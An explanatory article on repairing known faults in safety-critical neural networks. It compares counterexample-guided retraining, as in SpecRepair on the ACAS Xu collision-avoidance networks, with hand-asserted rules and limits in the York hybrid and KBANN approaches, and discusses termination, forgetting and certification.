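# Removing known faults from safety-critical neural networks: retraining, setting parameters by hand, and what a repaired network can be trusted to do

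## What counts as a fault, and the two ways to remove one

Neural network repair means changing a trained network so that it stops producing a particular unsafe output. Engineers repair a network when an analysis, a test or an accident shows that it breaks a safety requirement, and when training a new one would cost too much or lose behaviour that works. Repair matters most where a wrong output can injure someone, as in flight control, driving or medical diagnosis.

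In 2003, Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly at the University of York described two ways of making the change. Their safety lifecycle for neural networks was a sequence of development stages with safety analyses attached. If an analysis found a danger partway through training, the developers could train the network further on examples chosen to remove the danger, or an expcould write the correction into the network directly. Researchers have since developed both methods considerably, but how far to trust the repaired network is still an open question.

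### Why a network has no faulty line

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input passes through a series of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds the products and one more number, the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. Most work on repair uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If v holds the values of one layer, and W and b are the weights and biases of the next, then the next layer's values are ReLU(Wv + b).

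The network's parameters are its weights and biases. A training program sets them, rather than a person, by starting from arbitrary values and gradually adjusting them to reduce the error on a finite set of examples. The developers then rely on the network to generalise, that is, to give correct outputs for inputs outside those examples.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the arithmetic with a small network that has one input x, two hidden nodes and one output. One hidden node can compute ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(−x), and the first minus the second always equals x. If the weight on the second node's output is −0.9 instead of −1, positive inputs still give the right output, but an input of −10 gives −9. The obvious repair is to change that weight back to −1. Changing the weight that feeds the same node from −1 to about −1.11 would work just as well, because only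 the product of the two weights affects the output. Even though this network has only four weights, one cannot tell from the network alone which of them is wrong.

In conventional software, a programmer writes each line for a reason, and a reviewer can read the line, work out the reason and see whether the line matches it. Adler, Akram and colleagues (2019), in *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications*, narrowed 885 papers down to 43 on networks in safety-critical roles and noted that practices such as code inspection and restrictions on the programming language do not carry over easily to a trained network. Kurd and Kelly complained in an early paper, *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, that typical networks scatter their behaviour across the weights in a way no one can follow.

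### Fault, failure and hazard

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, failures and hazards. A fault is a defect in the network that can produce an unsafe output. A failure is an unsafe output that actually occurs on some input. A hazard is a condition of the whole system that could lead to harm. In the toy network, the weight of −0.9 is the fault and the output of −9 is the failure. If that output steers a vehicle, the hazard is the vehicle heading for an obstacle. The fault may cause no failure for years if the network receives no negative input. A failure need not lead to a hazard if a separate monitor overrides the output in time.

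*Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (Kurd, Kelly and Austin, 2007) lists several kinds of fault: a parameter with the wrong value, a structure of layers and neurons that cannot represent the desired function, an activation that occurs when it should not, and a connection that is missing or in the wrong place. In 2003, Kurd and Kelly had used "fault" to mean an input outside the specified input set, which is a problem with the input rather than the network. The later sense is more useful for repair, because a developer who changes the network can repair only defects in the network itself.

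### Stating a requirement so that a program can check it

To say that an output is unsafe, someone has to say which outputs are allowed. A safety constraint does this with two sets: a set X of inputs and a set Y of allowed outputs. The network satisfies the constraint if

net(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X.

*SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety property in this form, and most work on repair uses the same definition or something close to it. The constraint must hold for every point in X, which is usually a continuous region with infinitely many points, so testing cannot cover them all. However, a single x in X whose output falls outside Y is enough to refute the constraint, and such a point is called a counterexample.

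Two kinds of program can check whether a network satisfies the constraint. A verifier either proves that the constraint holds for all of X or returns a counterexample. A falsifier only searches for counterexamples. It is usually faster, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that the constraint holds.

The falsifier in Bauer-Marquart and colleagues' tool, SpecRepair, turns the constraint into a score that is negative exactly where the network violates it, then uses an off-the-shelf optimiser to minimise that score. The tool repairs the network against the counterexamples the optimiser finds, and calls a verifier once the optimiser finds no more. It typically needs only one call to the verifier. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023), however, the verifier often found further counterexamples after the falsifier could find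 none, and the network needed several more rounds of repair. This result, on networks small enough to verify, is direct evidence that a search can miss counterexamples that a verifier would find.

Verifiers have limits too. Each ReLU node either passes its value on or outputs zero, so a naive check of a network with n such nodes may have to split into 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on all instances, and a verifier may run out of time and return no answer. Many proofs also assume exact real-number arithmetic, whereas a computer running the network rounds at every step. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, had to write special rules for counterexamples that violate a constraint on one machine but might not on another, and they concede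 that the rules cannot settle such borderline cases for every implementation.

### The aircraft networks

Most repair methods are tested on the same set of networks, which come from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's original design is a lookup table that maps sensor measurements to advice and takes up more than 2 GB. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compare that with the 512 MB of memory in the latest variants of one commercial flight management computer. To save memory, the prototype replaced the table with 45 networks trained to imitate it, which together need less than 3 MB.

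Each of the 45 networks takes five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ to the intruder measured from the aircraft's own heading, the intruder's relative heading ψ, and the speeds of both aircraft, v_own and v_int. It returns a score for each of five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advice with the lowest score is chosen. Which network is used depends on the previous advice (five values) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU nodes in total and around 13,000 parameters, which was large for a verifier in 2017. Ladner and colleagues still include the set in the main track of the 2026 competition, alongside an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

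Katz and colleagues wrote ten safety properties for these networks. Property 3 says that if the intruder is directly ahead and coming towards the aircraft, the network must not advise clear of conflict. In symbols, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

X: 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

Y: the score for clear of conflict is not the lowest of the five.

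The intruder is within about three and a half degrees of dead ahead and flying in almost the opposite direction, and at these speeds the two aircraft close the gap in under a second. Katz and colleagues proved the property for 42 of the networks but left three out of the test, and *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) reports that two of those three violate it. Katz and colleagues probably left them out because these networks apply when the previous advice was clear of conflict and vertical separation will last at least another 60 seconds. By then the aircraft will have passed each other at different heights, so clear of conflict is reasonable advice.

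So a counterexample may mean that someone defined X too broadly, rather than that the network has a fault. Property 2 is the best-known case. It requires that the advice "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated it. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later found acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even for a distant intruder. Yet Bauer-Marquart and colleagues use property 2 as the running example of unsafe behaviour that their tool removes. Success rates on this benchmark therefore include some repairs of behaviour that Katz and colleagues had reported as acceptable.

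Under property 8, when vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the network may advise only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. After about eleven hours of computing, the verifier found an input that violated this property, and on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy. Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would deal with it. They could be confident that the fault was real because they could check the network's output against the table, which is not possible in most other applications of neural networks because few have such a table.

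### The York criteria and the choice between training and assertion

Kurd and Kelly started from a different worry. Industry already used neural networks in safety-related work, but mostly to give advice, because nobody had produced a convincing safety case for letting them decide. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. High accuracy on a test set did not amount to one in their view, since it left the network a black box. They proposed a top goal, G1, that the network is acceptably safe to perform its specified function in its safety-critical context, and four criteria that together support it:

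- G2: the network's mapping from inputs to outputs is safe.
- G3: its observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable, so that an output which was safe does not turn unsafe as learning continues.
- G4: it tolerates faults in its inputs.
- G5: it does not create hazardous outputs, whatever the state of the input. Output monitors or fixed bounds might serve here.

The 2003 version of G2 required the functions to be "correctly mapped", judged against the desired function. By 2007 this had become "safely mapped", and Kurd, Kelly and Austin explain "safely" to mean that potential hazards are mitigated or controlled. A network could now meet G2 without matching the whole desired function.

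Meeting G2 takes a network that an analyst can read, and the York answer was a hybrid network, whose structure corresponds to explicit if-then rules. Development begins with experts writing down what they know as rules, which may be incomplete or partly wrong. An algorithm translates the rules into neurons, connections and weights. Training on data then refines the rules and may add neurons for new ones. Another algorithm extracts the rules again, and analysts examine them for hazards. The revised rules go back into a network for a further stage of training, which may adjust the rules within set limits but may not alter the structure, and which can continue while the network is in service. On paper the path runs from rules down to network and back up, twice over, and so traces a W. (The European aviation regulator EASA also has a W-shaped development process for machine learning. It extends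 the older V-shaped model of engineering with stages for training and learning assurance, and does not require a network made of rules.)

The analyst chooses between the two kinds of repair during the first stage of training, in the pauses between epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The analyst extracts the current rules and looks for any that could contribute to a hazard. In the aircraft example, suppose training has produced a rule that advises "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is slow, even when it is close and straight ahead. The analyst can change the rule by hand, adding a condition on distance and putting the amended rule back. Or the analyst can assemble new training examples of slow, close intruders and let further training correct the rule. Kurd, Kelly and Austin allow both and do not rank them. They also let the analyst assert rules before training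 begins, to rule out a specific hazard from the start, and they later applied the idea of fixed limits to a network of fuzzy rules.

Manual assertion of this kind needs an explicit rule, and ordinary networks such as those in ACAS Xu have no visible rules. Modern versions of the idea therefore change the parameters themselves. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) states the task in general form: given a network with parameters θ⁰ and a constraint (X, Y), find new parameters θ, differing from θ⁰ in at most k places, such that the output lies in Y for every input in X. A person specifies the constraint, and a solver can search for a θ that satisfies it. Retraining also produces a new θ, but it generally changes a great many parameters at once and aims at low error on examples, so any proof has to come afterwards. The limit k is useful in practice because a smaller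 change leaves more of the existing safety case valid.

### Partial but safe

Kurd, Kelly and Austin proposed that certification could rest on a "partial-but-safe" network, one that covers only part of the desired function, provided that developers have identified and mitigated all the hazards in that part. They did not expect anyone to show that a network had learned the whole function, because people choose neural networks largely for problems they cannot specify completely, and so there may be no complete specification to compare the network with.

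This is a sensible alternative to an impossible standard, but much depends on the word "all". Kurd and Kelly had written in 2003 that, even for conventional software, the hard part of an analytical safety argument is producing enough evidence that every hazard has been found and dealt with. An analyst might make a fair attempt at this for a hybrid network with a few dozen readable rules. For an ordinary network, the nearest equivalent is a list of constraints and a verifier, and the list may cover very little of the input range. Property 3, for example, covers roughly one part in 40 million of an ACAS Xu network's input range, measured by volume. Volume is a poor guide to risk, since near-collisions are concentrated in small parts of the range, and some of the other properties are far broader. Property 7, which forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large, spans the whole input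 range of its network, but it is also the only property on which the 2017 verifier ran out of time without settling a single case.

Unlike a partial function, which is undefined outside its domain, a network returns five scores for any five numbers, including combinations that no rule, constraint or test has covered. Unless something else in the system intercepts the result, the aircraft will act on it. Criteria G4 and G5 require protection in these cases but don't show how to obtain it from the network itself.

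A repair may also correct related faults among those inputs, even though nobody used them in making it, which is called repair generalisation. It may also spoil outputs that were right before, and the performance lost this way is called drawdown. A proof over X covers neither effect outside X, and statistical arguments give separate grounds for doubting that a list of known faults is ever complete. The York condition covers only hazards that someone has looked for, in the part of the function that someone has analysed. Removing every known fault therefore doesn't establish that the network behaves safely on inputs nobody has checked, and whether it does may depend on which kind of repair was used.

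## The case for retraining

People who favour retraining treat a failure as evidence about a whole region of inputs. The output of a ReLU network varies continuously with its input, so if the network wrongly chooses "clear of conflict" by a clear margin at one point, it also chooses it at every point close enough to that one. The network has learned the wrong function there, so the natural remedy is to retrain it on better data. In the York example, an analyst who collects new cases of slow, close intruders is relying on retraining to also correct the network's advice for other such cases that she did not collect.

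It is reasonable to expect retraining on some inputs to improve others, because the network uses the same parameters for every input. Take a model with one input, y = wx + b, whose output at x = 2 is too low. Training changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the output at that point, so it adds 2η to w and η to b, where η is the step size. The output at any x then changes by η(2x + 1). With η = 0.1, the output rises by 0.5 at x = 2, by 0.7 at x = 3 and by 0.3 at x = 1. It also falls by 0.3 at x = −2, where it may already have been correct. In deep networks too, at least for small steps, a step made for one input changes the output at another according to how similarly the two outputs depend on the parameters. Inputs that the network processes similarly therefore tend to improve together.

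In *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024) measured how well such corrections carry over to test runs. They steered a simulated robot through a hospital by joystick, trained a network to imitate the recordings, and trained a second network to predict collisions from the robot's range sensors. Then they retrained the first network on the same recordings, with a penalty for every predicted collision. Over 200 test runs, the share that reached the goal rose from 68.7% to 98.1%. The share of collision-free samples rose from 74.4% to 97.8%, counting any range reading under 0.3 metres as a collision.

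Their other experiment used a powered prosthetic lower leg. They set limits on heel pressure and on how fast the ankle could turn, and retrained the network until every sample in the repair set met the limits. Retraining corrected at least 99% of the unsafe samples in a separate test set, but it increased the error in the predicted ankle angle by 2% to 30% on samples that were already safe. The study involved only one person walking, so it is good evidence that a correction carries over to new samples from a familiar situation, but it provides hardly any evidence about unfamiliar situations.

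### Searching and correcting in turn

Counterexample-guided repair makes a procedure out of this idea. It needs a score f like SpecRepair's, negative exactly when an output is not allowed. For property 3 of the aircraft networks, which forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is coming head-on, f can be the network's score for "clear of conflict" minus the lowest of its other four scores. It also needs a task loss J(θ), which measures how badly a network with parameters θ does its ordinary job. The developers would like to solve

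minimise J(θ) subject to f(net_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x ∈ X.

This problem has one condition for each point of X, usually infinitely many, and ordinary training cannot handle it. The loop works with a finite list of points instead:

1. Search X for an input on which the network violates the constraint.
2. Add that input to the list.
3. Minimise J(θ) subject to f(net_θ(xᵢ)) ≥ 0 at every point xᵢ on the list.
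4. Search again with the new parameters, and stop when a verifier proves that no counterexample remains.

Old counterexamples stay on the list, so a later correction cannot bring one back unnoticed.

In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, David Boetius, Stefan Leue and Tobias Sutter use an example small enough to work by hand. The network is net_θ(x) = θ − x, with one input and one parameter. Its output must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1. The task loss is |θ|, so training without the constraint gives θ = 0, which makes every x above 0 in that range a counterexample.

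Suppose the verifier first returns x = 0.4, where the output is −0.4. The smallest |θ| that makes this output acceptable is 0.4. This correction also repairs every input between 0 and 0.4, although none of those was on the list. Inputs above 0.4 still fail. In the second round the verifier returns x = 1, where the output is now −0.6. The list now holds 0.4 and 1, and the smallest |θ| that satisfies both conditions is 1. On the third search the lowest output in the range is 1 − 1 = 0, which is allowed, so the loop stops.

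Each round of the loop minimises the loss under only some of the conditions in the full problem. If the result meets all of them, no other θ that does so can have a lower loss. For a deep network, training usually finds only a local minimum, meaning parameters that no small change would improve. In that case, a result that meets all the conditions is a local minimum of the full problem too.

### Ways to remove a counterexample

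Most of the work is in step 3, because training programs are built to lower a loss rather than enforce conditions. The oldest approach is to give each counterexample a correct label, add it to the training data and train again. This is close to what Kurd, Kelly and Austin had in mind. It is simple, but one new example may have little effect among thousands of old ones, and there is no guarantee that the network will fit it.

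Boetius, Leue and Sutter repaired small regression models that predict a number's position in a sorted list of 190,000, with a permitted error of 100 places. An exact solver, which finds a repair whenever one exists, brought the share of models within the limit to 72%. Relabelling and retraining reached 30%. Retraining with a penalty, as in SpecRepair, reached 58% even though they allowed it fewer rounds. These linear models are much simpler than a neural network, but the results show that relabelling can fail on a model that some choice of parameters would fix.

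Adversarial training searches for bad inputs during training. Developers use it mostly on image classifiers, to make every image within a small distance δ of a given image keep the correct label. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) give this constraint as a typical repair target. For each training image, the program looks within that distance for the altered version with the highest loss, then trains the network on that version with the original label. The altered images need no new labels, because a tiny alteration does not change what the picture shows. However, the program only lowers a loss summed over many images, and the total can be low even when some images still violate the constraint. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues distinguish such methods from formal repair for this reason.

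Their own tool, SpecRepair, turns each condition into a penalty. If J is the original training loss and x₁, …, x_N are the counterexamples found so far, the tool trains the network to minimise

J(θ) + Σᵢ μᵢ · max(0, −f(net_θ(xᵢ))).

The penalty for a counterexample is zero if the network handles it acceptably, and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. Each weight μᵢ starts at 1. After a period of training, the tool doubles the weight of every counterexample the network still gets wrong, then continues training from the current parameters.

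The small network above shows why doubling the weight μ helps. With the single counterexample x = 1, the penalised loss is |θ| + μ · max(0, 1 − θ). If μ = 1, the loss is 1 for every θ between 0 and 1, so moving θ from its faulty value of 0 towards 1 does not reduce it. If μ = 2, the loss is 2 − θ over the same range and rises once θ passes 1, so the minimum is at θ = 1. A large enough weight gives the same answer as the strict condition, and the tool finds such a weight by trial.

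The penalty also needs no correct label. Property 3 rules out "clear of conflict" but doesn't specify whether the aircraft should turn left or right, or how sharply. A developer who relabels has to choose a turn, whereas with the penalty, the task loss determines which permitted turn the network learns to advise.

SpecRepair uses a falsifier to find counterexamples until a verifier makes the final check. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues let the falsifier keep searching for the lowest score it can find, rather than stop at the first violation, because they repaired more networks that way.

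They also argue that a repair should take the original task loss into account. Some other methods look for the smallest possible change in the parameters, without using the training data. But a small change in one parameter can alter many outputs, because the parameter contributes to all of them. The task loss measures the damage on the data directly. In their aircraft tests, the median repaired network gave the same advice as the original on 99.5% of sampled inputs.

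### Whether the loop ends

Each correction can create new counterexamples, so the loop might never stop. Boetius, Leue and Sutter proved that it does stop for some simple models, assuming the verifier always returns the worst violation in X.

Linear regression models are the easiest case. If the score f is linear in the input and X is a box, the worst violation always lies at a corner of the box. Once a corner is on the list, every later version of the model has to satisfy the constraint there, so the verifier can return each corner only once. A five-dimensional box has 32 corners, so the loop ends after at most 32 corrections.

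The proof extends to a single ReLU neuron, and to linear classifiers, which consist of one neuron with a different activation function. When one input of such a neuron increases and the others stay fixed, the output either never falls or never rises. From any worst point, one can therefore move each input in turn to the edge of the box without making the violation smaller, so some corner is just as bad. Networks with hidden layers don't have this property, so their worst point can lie anywhere inside the box and can move whenever the parameters change.

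If the input set X is unbounded, the loop can run forever. One of the paper's examples has a single parameter θ and two outputs, ReLU(−θ) and ReLU(θ − x), which must add up to at least 1 for every real number x. The loss is the first output. If θ starts at 1, both outputs are 0 at x = 1, which is the largest possible violation. Setting θ = 2 satisfies the constraint at that point with zero loss. The verifier then returns x = 2, training moves θ to 3, and the cycle continues indefinitely. Setting θ = −1 would satisfy the constraint for every x, with a loss of 1, but each round moves θ further from that value. To get the same behaviour from a conventional fully connected network, Boetius, Leue and Sutter had to restrict the loop to adjusting one parameter. In practice sensors have limited ranges, so bounded input sets matter more.

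The repair can also fail to terminate on a bounded set if the verifier may return any counterexample. Take the network θ − x again, with x between 0 and 1, and suppose the verifier returns 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, then 1/3, always a little above the current θ. Each correction raises θ just enough to fix the latest counterexample, so the values approach 1/2 and never reach the correct answer, 1. A verifier that returned the worst violation would return x = 1 first, and the repair would finish in one round.

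That leaves the case developers care about most, in which the network has hidden layers, the input set is bounded and the verifier returns the worst violation. Boetius, Leue and Sutter could not determine in 2023 whether repair always terminates in this case, and nobody appears to have settled the question since. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, still cite the 2023 result when they write that repair by fine-tuning does not guarantee termination or even progress. They prove that their own procedure terminates, but it patches the logic circuit of a special kind of controller and involves no retraining.

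A small safety margin avoids the creeping sequence. Suppose each correction must raise the output at the listed points to at least 0.01 instead of 0. Any new counterexample lies above the current θ, so every round raises θ by more than 0.01, and the loop ends within 100 rounds whichever counterexamples the verifier returns. The loop also ends for a network with hidden layers and a bounded input set if the parameters stay within fixed bounds and every correction succeeds, because each new set of parameters then differs from all earlier ones by at least a fixed amount, and only finitely many such sets fit within the bounds. Training does not guarantee either condition. SpecRepair does use a margin, which Boetius, Leue and Sutter set at 0.0001, and this may be part of why the loop tends to stop in practice.

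In the experiments, the loop of verification and retraining tended to stop. The experiments compared two modes of the same verifier, one that stopped at the first counterexample and one that continued until it had found the worst. On the aircraft networks and on a classifier of handwritten digits, stopping early gave the faster repair in most cases. Searching for the worst violation often saved a round or two, but each search took much longer. Within a limit of three hours per repair, the early-stopping mode repaired all 34 aircraft networks in the test and the other mode repaired about 82% of them. On smaller networks the choice made little difference. Some repairs failed because time ran out or because training could not remove the counterexamples already found, but none of these took an unusually large number of rounds.

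So the mode with the weaker theoretical support did better. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues' preference for the worst counterexamples can still be right for a falsifier, which finds severe violations with little computation. One common falsifier gave the fastest repair of the digit classifier in 70% of cases. But it generally found no counterexamples in the aircraft networks, although all of them had some, so a developer who relied on it alone would have passed unsafe networks as safe.

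### Objections

Advocates of retraining point out that it can end in a proof covering every input in X, including those the loop never listed. Critics complain that it gives no assurance until then. While the loop runs, the developers have a network that behaves acceptably on a list of points, and they can't say in advance whether a proof will follow. Of the 36 aircraft repair problems in Bauer-Marquart and colleagues' tests, 28 ended in a proof and six ran out of time. In the other two, the falsifier found no more counterexamples but the verifier was inconclusive, so the developers cannot tell whether the repaired network is safe on X. A proof also requires a network small enough for a verifier to handle. Developers of language models retrain routinely, but no verifier can supply such a proof for models of that size.

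The time retraining takes is a weaker objection when training continues from the existing parameters, as it does in counterexample-guided repair. SpecRepair works this way, and its median time on the aircraft networks was under ten minutes. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, studied controllers that come with a barrier certificate, a function whose values prove that the system never enters an unsafe region. When a new obstacle appears, the old proof no longer applies. Retraining the controller and certificate from scratch failed in most of their tests, and where it worked, their local repair was 17.3 times faster on average. Lv and colleagues also retrain, but only in the region around the obstacle, when adjustments that need less computation fail.

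Majd and colleagues found that retraining had a similar advantage over reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by trial and error. Their retraining used three and a half hours of robot time, including the recordings and the data for the collision model. Two reinforcement learning methods designed for safety needed at least 15 hours more to reach about the same success rate during training, although their networks were slightly better at avoiding collisions.

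Forgetting is a more serious problem. Kresse and colleagues object that retraining changes a controller's behaviour globally and may therefore introduce new failures. The model y = wx + b from the start of this section shows how this happens. The step that raised the output at x = 2 also lowered it at x = −2, because the calculation ignored what the model had already learned there. If the training data include examples near −2, the error there grows and later steps raise the output again, until the parameters fit both regions as well as they can. Without such examples, training does not correct the change, so a network forgets most easily where its retraining data are sparse. Forgetting and the spread of corrections both result from shared parameters, so a developer cannot simply eliminate one and keep the other.

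The usual defence is to train on the old task and the new counterexamples together, as SpecRepair does. Majd and colleagues use a variant whose loss measures how far the network's outputs have moved from its earlier ones. These methods seem to limit the damage without preventing it. To check for side effects, Boetius, Leue and Sutter compared repaired aircraft networks with the originals on a grid of more than 24 million inputs, leaving out those where the original had violated the constraint. The median network gave the same advice on 99.6% of them. On the other 0.4%, nearly 100,000 inputs, the advice changed although the constraint had not required it. Some of these changes may be improvements, since the comparison measures only agreement with the original network.

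A developer can also protect other known constraints by including them all in the loop together, so that repairing one cannot break another unnoticed. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tried this with five properties on one aircraft network, but the attempt ran out of time.

Penalties partly meet the need for correct labels, because they require only a statement of what is forbidden. They do not help when the mistake happened before the forbidden outcome. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches an obstacle too fast to stop, where no action is safe because the car failed to brake several steps earlier. A constraint on the final moment would push training to change an output that could not have prevented the crash. Majd and colleagues address this by penalising predicted consequences, but retraining spreads errors in its evidence as well as corrections, so the repair depends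 on accurate predictions. When their collision model was less than 96% accurate, the retrained robot still mostly avoided collisions but reached its goal in fewer than 90% of runs.

The original training data may also be lost, private or owned by someone else. The data for the aircraft networks are not public, so Bauer-Marquart and colleagues drew random inputs, recorded the unrepaired network's outputs, and used these pairs as training data. This protects the network's existing behaviour well, and it explains part of the close agreement between the networks before and after repair. But it also treats the old network as correct everywhere except at the listed counterexamples. If the network has an undiscovered fault, its wrong outputs become training targets, and each round of retraining trains the network to keep them. The argument for retraining was that a correction would spread to related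 faults nobody had listed, but the task loss opposes that spread wherever the copied outputs are wrong.

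## The case for asserting rules and limits by hand

Correcting a network by hand requires no training data, so nobody has to treat the old network's outputs as a guide to what is right, but someone must be able to see what is wrong. The York argument for manual assertion is that an analyst who can read a fault as a rule can rewrite the rule, work out exactly which inputs the change affects and explain the change in the safety case.

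Kurd and Kelly wanted safety cases to rest on evidence about the network itself rather than on a record of the procedures its developers had followed. A readable rule is good evidence of this kind because a reviewer can compare it directly with the hazard that prompted it. In 2003, a developer who retrained a network could offer little more than a better test result. Rules have less of an advantage today, since a verifier can sometimes prove that a small retrained network satisfies a constraint. But a reviewer can still learn from a rule why the network gives a particular output, which the proof doesn't show.

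### From a rule to weights

Correcting a network through its rules requires a way to turn rules into weights. For this, the York group built on KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks), which Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed at the University of Wisconsin. *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* explains that KBANN builds a network whose structure matches the dependencies between the rules, with a node for each rule and a link to that node for each of the rule's conditions.

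For a rule whose conditions must all hold, KBANN puts a weight of w on every condition that must be true and −w on every one that must be false. If P conditions must be true, the node's threshold is (P − ½)w. The node adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts the threshold and applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An output above 0.5 counts as true.

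When every condition holds, the weighted sum is Pw, which is w/2 above the threshold. If any condition fails, the sum is at most (P − 1)w, which is w/2 below the threshold. The node therefore gives the right answer for every combination of true and false inputs.

The rule "if hot and not vented, cut fuel" requires only one condition, "hot", to be true, so P = 1. With w = 4, the threshold is 2.

| Hot | Vented | Weighted sum | Sum minus threshold | Output | Cut fuel? |
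|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.88 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 | no |
| 0 | 1 | −4 | −6 | 0.002 | no |

*Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2019), a survey, notes that a network with suitably constrained weights can reproduce this kind of if-then inference exactly. With a sigmoid the match is only approximate, and the errors can add up when the conclusion of one rule is a condition of another. Suppose a rule needs five conclusions to be true, each with weight w = 4, and each arrives as 0.88 instead of 1. The weighted sum is 5 × 4 × 0.88 = 17.6, but the threshold is 18, so the rule doesn't fire even though all its conditions hold. Raising w to 10 solves the problem here, but larger weights push the node's total towards the flat ends of the sigmoid, where training is slow. A correct set of rules can therefore still produce a faulty network, so someone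 has to check the translation from rules to weights.

### Correcting one rule

Now suppose that above a certain temperature, venting cannot cool the equipment. The rule in the table leaves the fuel on whenever the vent is open, however hot the equipment gets. The analyst adds a second rule, "if very hot, cut fuel". *Connectionist Theory Refinement* shows that when two rules have the same conclusion, KBANN gives each rule its own node and uses another node to combine them. The combining node has a weight of 4 on each rule and a threshold of 2, so either rule is enough to cut the fuel.

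When the equipment is very hot and the vent is open, the old rule's node gives 0.12 and the new rule's gives 0.88. These add up to 1, so the combining node computes 4 × 1 − 2 = 2 and outputs 0.88, which cuts the fuel. For every other combination of inputs, the decision is the same as before.

The main advantage over retraining is that the analyst knows before testing which decisions the repair will change. It changes the decision in every case where the equipment is very hot and vented, including cases nobody has tried, and in no others. After retraining, the developers have to check to find out which other decisions have changed.

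However, the repair is only as good as the analyst's knowledge. If she sets "very hot" to begin at 900 °C but venting already fails at 850 °C, the network will leave the fuel on between those temperatures, and the translation will not reveal the mistake.

### Keeping the rule through later training

Towell and Shavlik designed KBANN to improve rough rules by training on examples, not for safety, and they say the inserted rules need be neither complete nor correct. But training can change a correct rule as easily as a wrong one. If it lowers the weight on "hot" from 4 to 1.5 and leaves the threshold at 2, the total for hot, unvented equipment becomes −0.5 and the output falls to 0.38, so the fuel stays on when the rule should shut it off.

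*Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) reports that training a KBANN network often corrupts the initial rules. *Informed Machine Learning* (2019) describes a step in the method that perturbs all the weights before training begins. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* also covers a 1993 alternative by Fletcher and Obradovic, which learns new rules by adding nodes and so leaves the original rules intact. However, the new nodes may still outweigh an original rule if they feed the same output.

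The York group's solution was to limit what training may change. In the fuel example, developers could require the weight on "hot" to stay at least 1 above the threshold. If the node has no other inputs, its output for hot, unvented equipment cannot fall below σ(1), or 0.73. The training program only has to enforce the limit after each step.

To choose such limits, the analyst considers how training might alter each rule by adding, removing or reversing a condition. If training removed "not vented", the network would cut the fuel whenever the equipment was hot, which is wasteful but safe. If it reversed that condition, the network would leave the fuel on when the equipment was hot and unvented. Two conditions are easy to examine this way, but a rule that could draw on ten has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions, because each condition can be required, forbidden or absent. The analyst would have to rule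 out whole groups of versions at once.

She also has to read the rules back out of the trained network. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik tested a method for this on molecular biology problems. The extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the networks and better than rules from a system that refined the symbolic rules directly. This supports the York approach because it suggests that a network of this type can remain readable after training.

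For a safety case, though, similar accuracy isn't enough. If a network and its extracted rules are each right on 95% of inputs, they could still disagree on as many as 10%, so the network could have a hazard even if an analyst finds none in the rules. The analyst can avoid this problem by building a new network from the approved rules, but any further training brings it back unless fixed limits cover everything that matters.

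### Fuzzy rules and the gas turbine

A controller often has to choose a quantity, such as a rate of fuel flow, which is difficult with yes-or-no rules. Fuzzy rules deal with this by letting a condition hold to a degree between 0 and 1. An engine might be "hot" to degree 0.6 and "warm" to degree 0.4, and the controller then blends the outputs of the rules for hot and warm engines.

The York group used the fuzzy self-organising map. A self-organising map is a network in which training makes neighbouring nodes respond to similar inputs. In the fuzzy version the nodes represent fuzzy rules, so training can adjust when a rule applies and the value it outputs. An engineer can still read the trained rules as statements about hot and warm engines.

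In *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, Kurd and Kelly (2007) added safety constraints to this map and called the result a "safety critical artificial neural network" (SCANN). The constraints come from a hazard analysis, and the network can keep learning within them. Kurd and Kelly argue that it could therefore be certified for highly critical roles even though its behaviour keeps changing.

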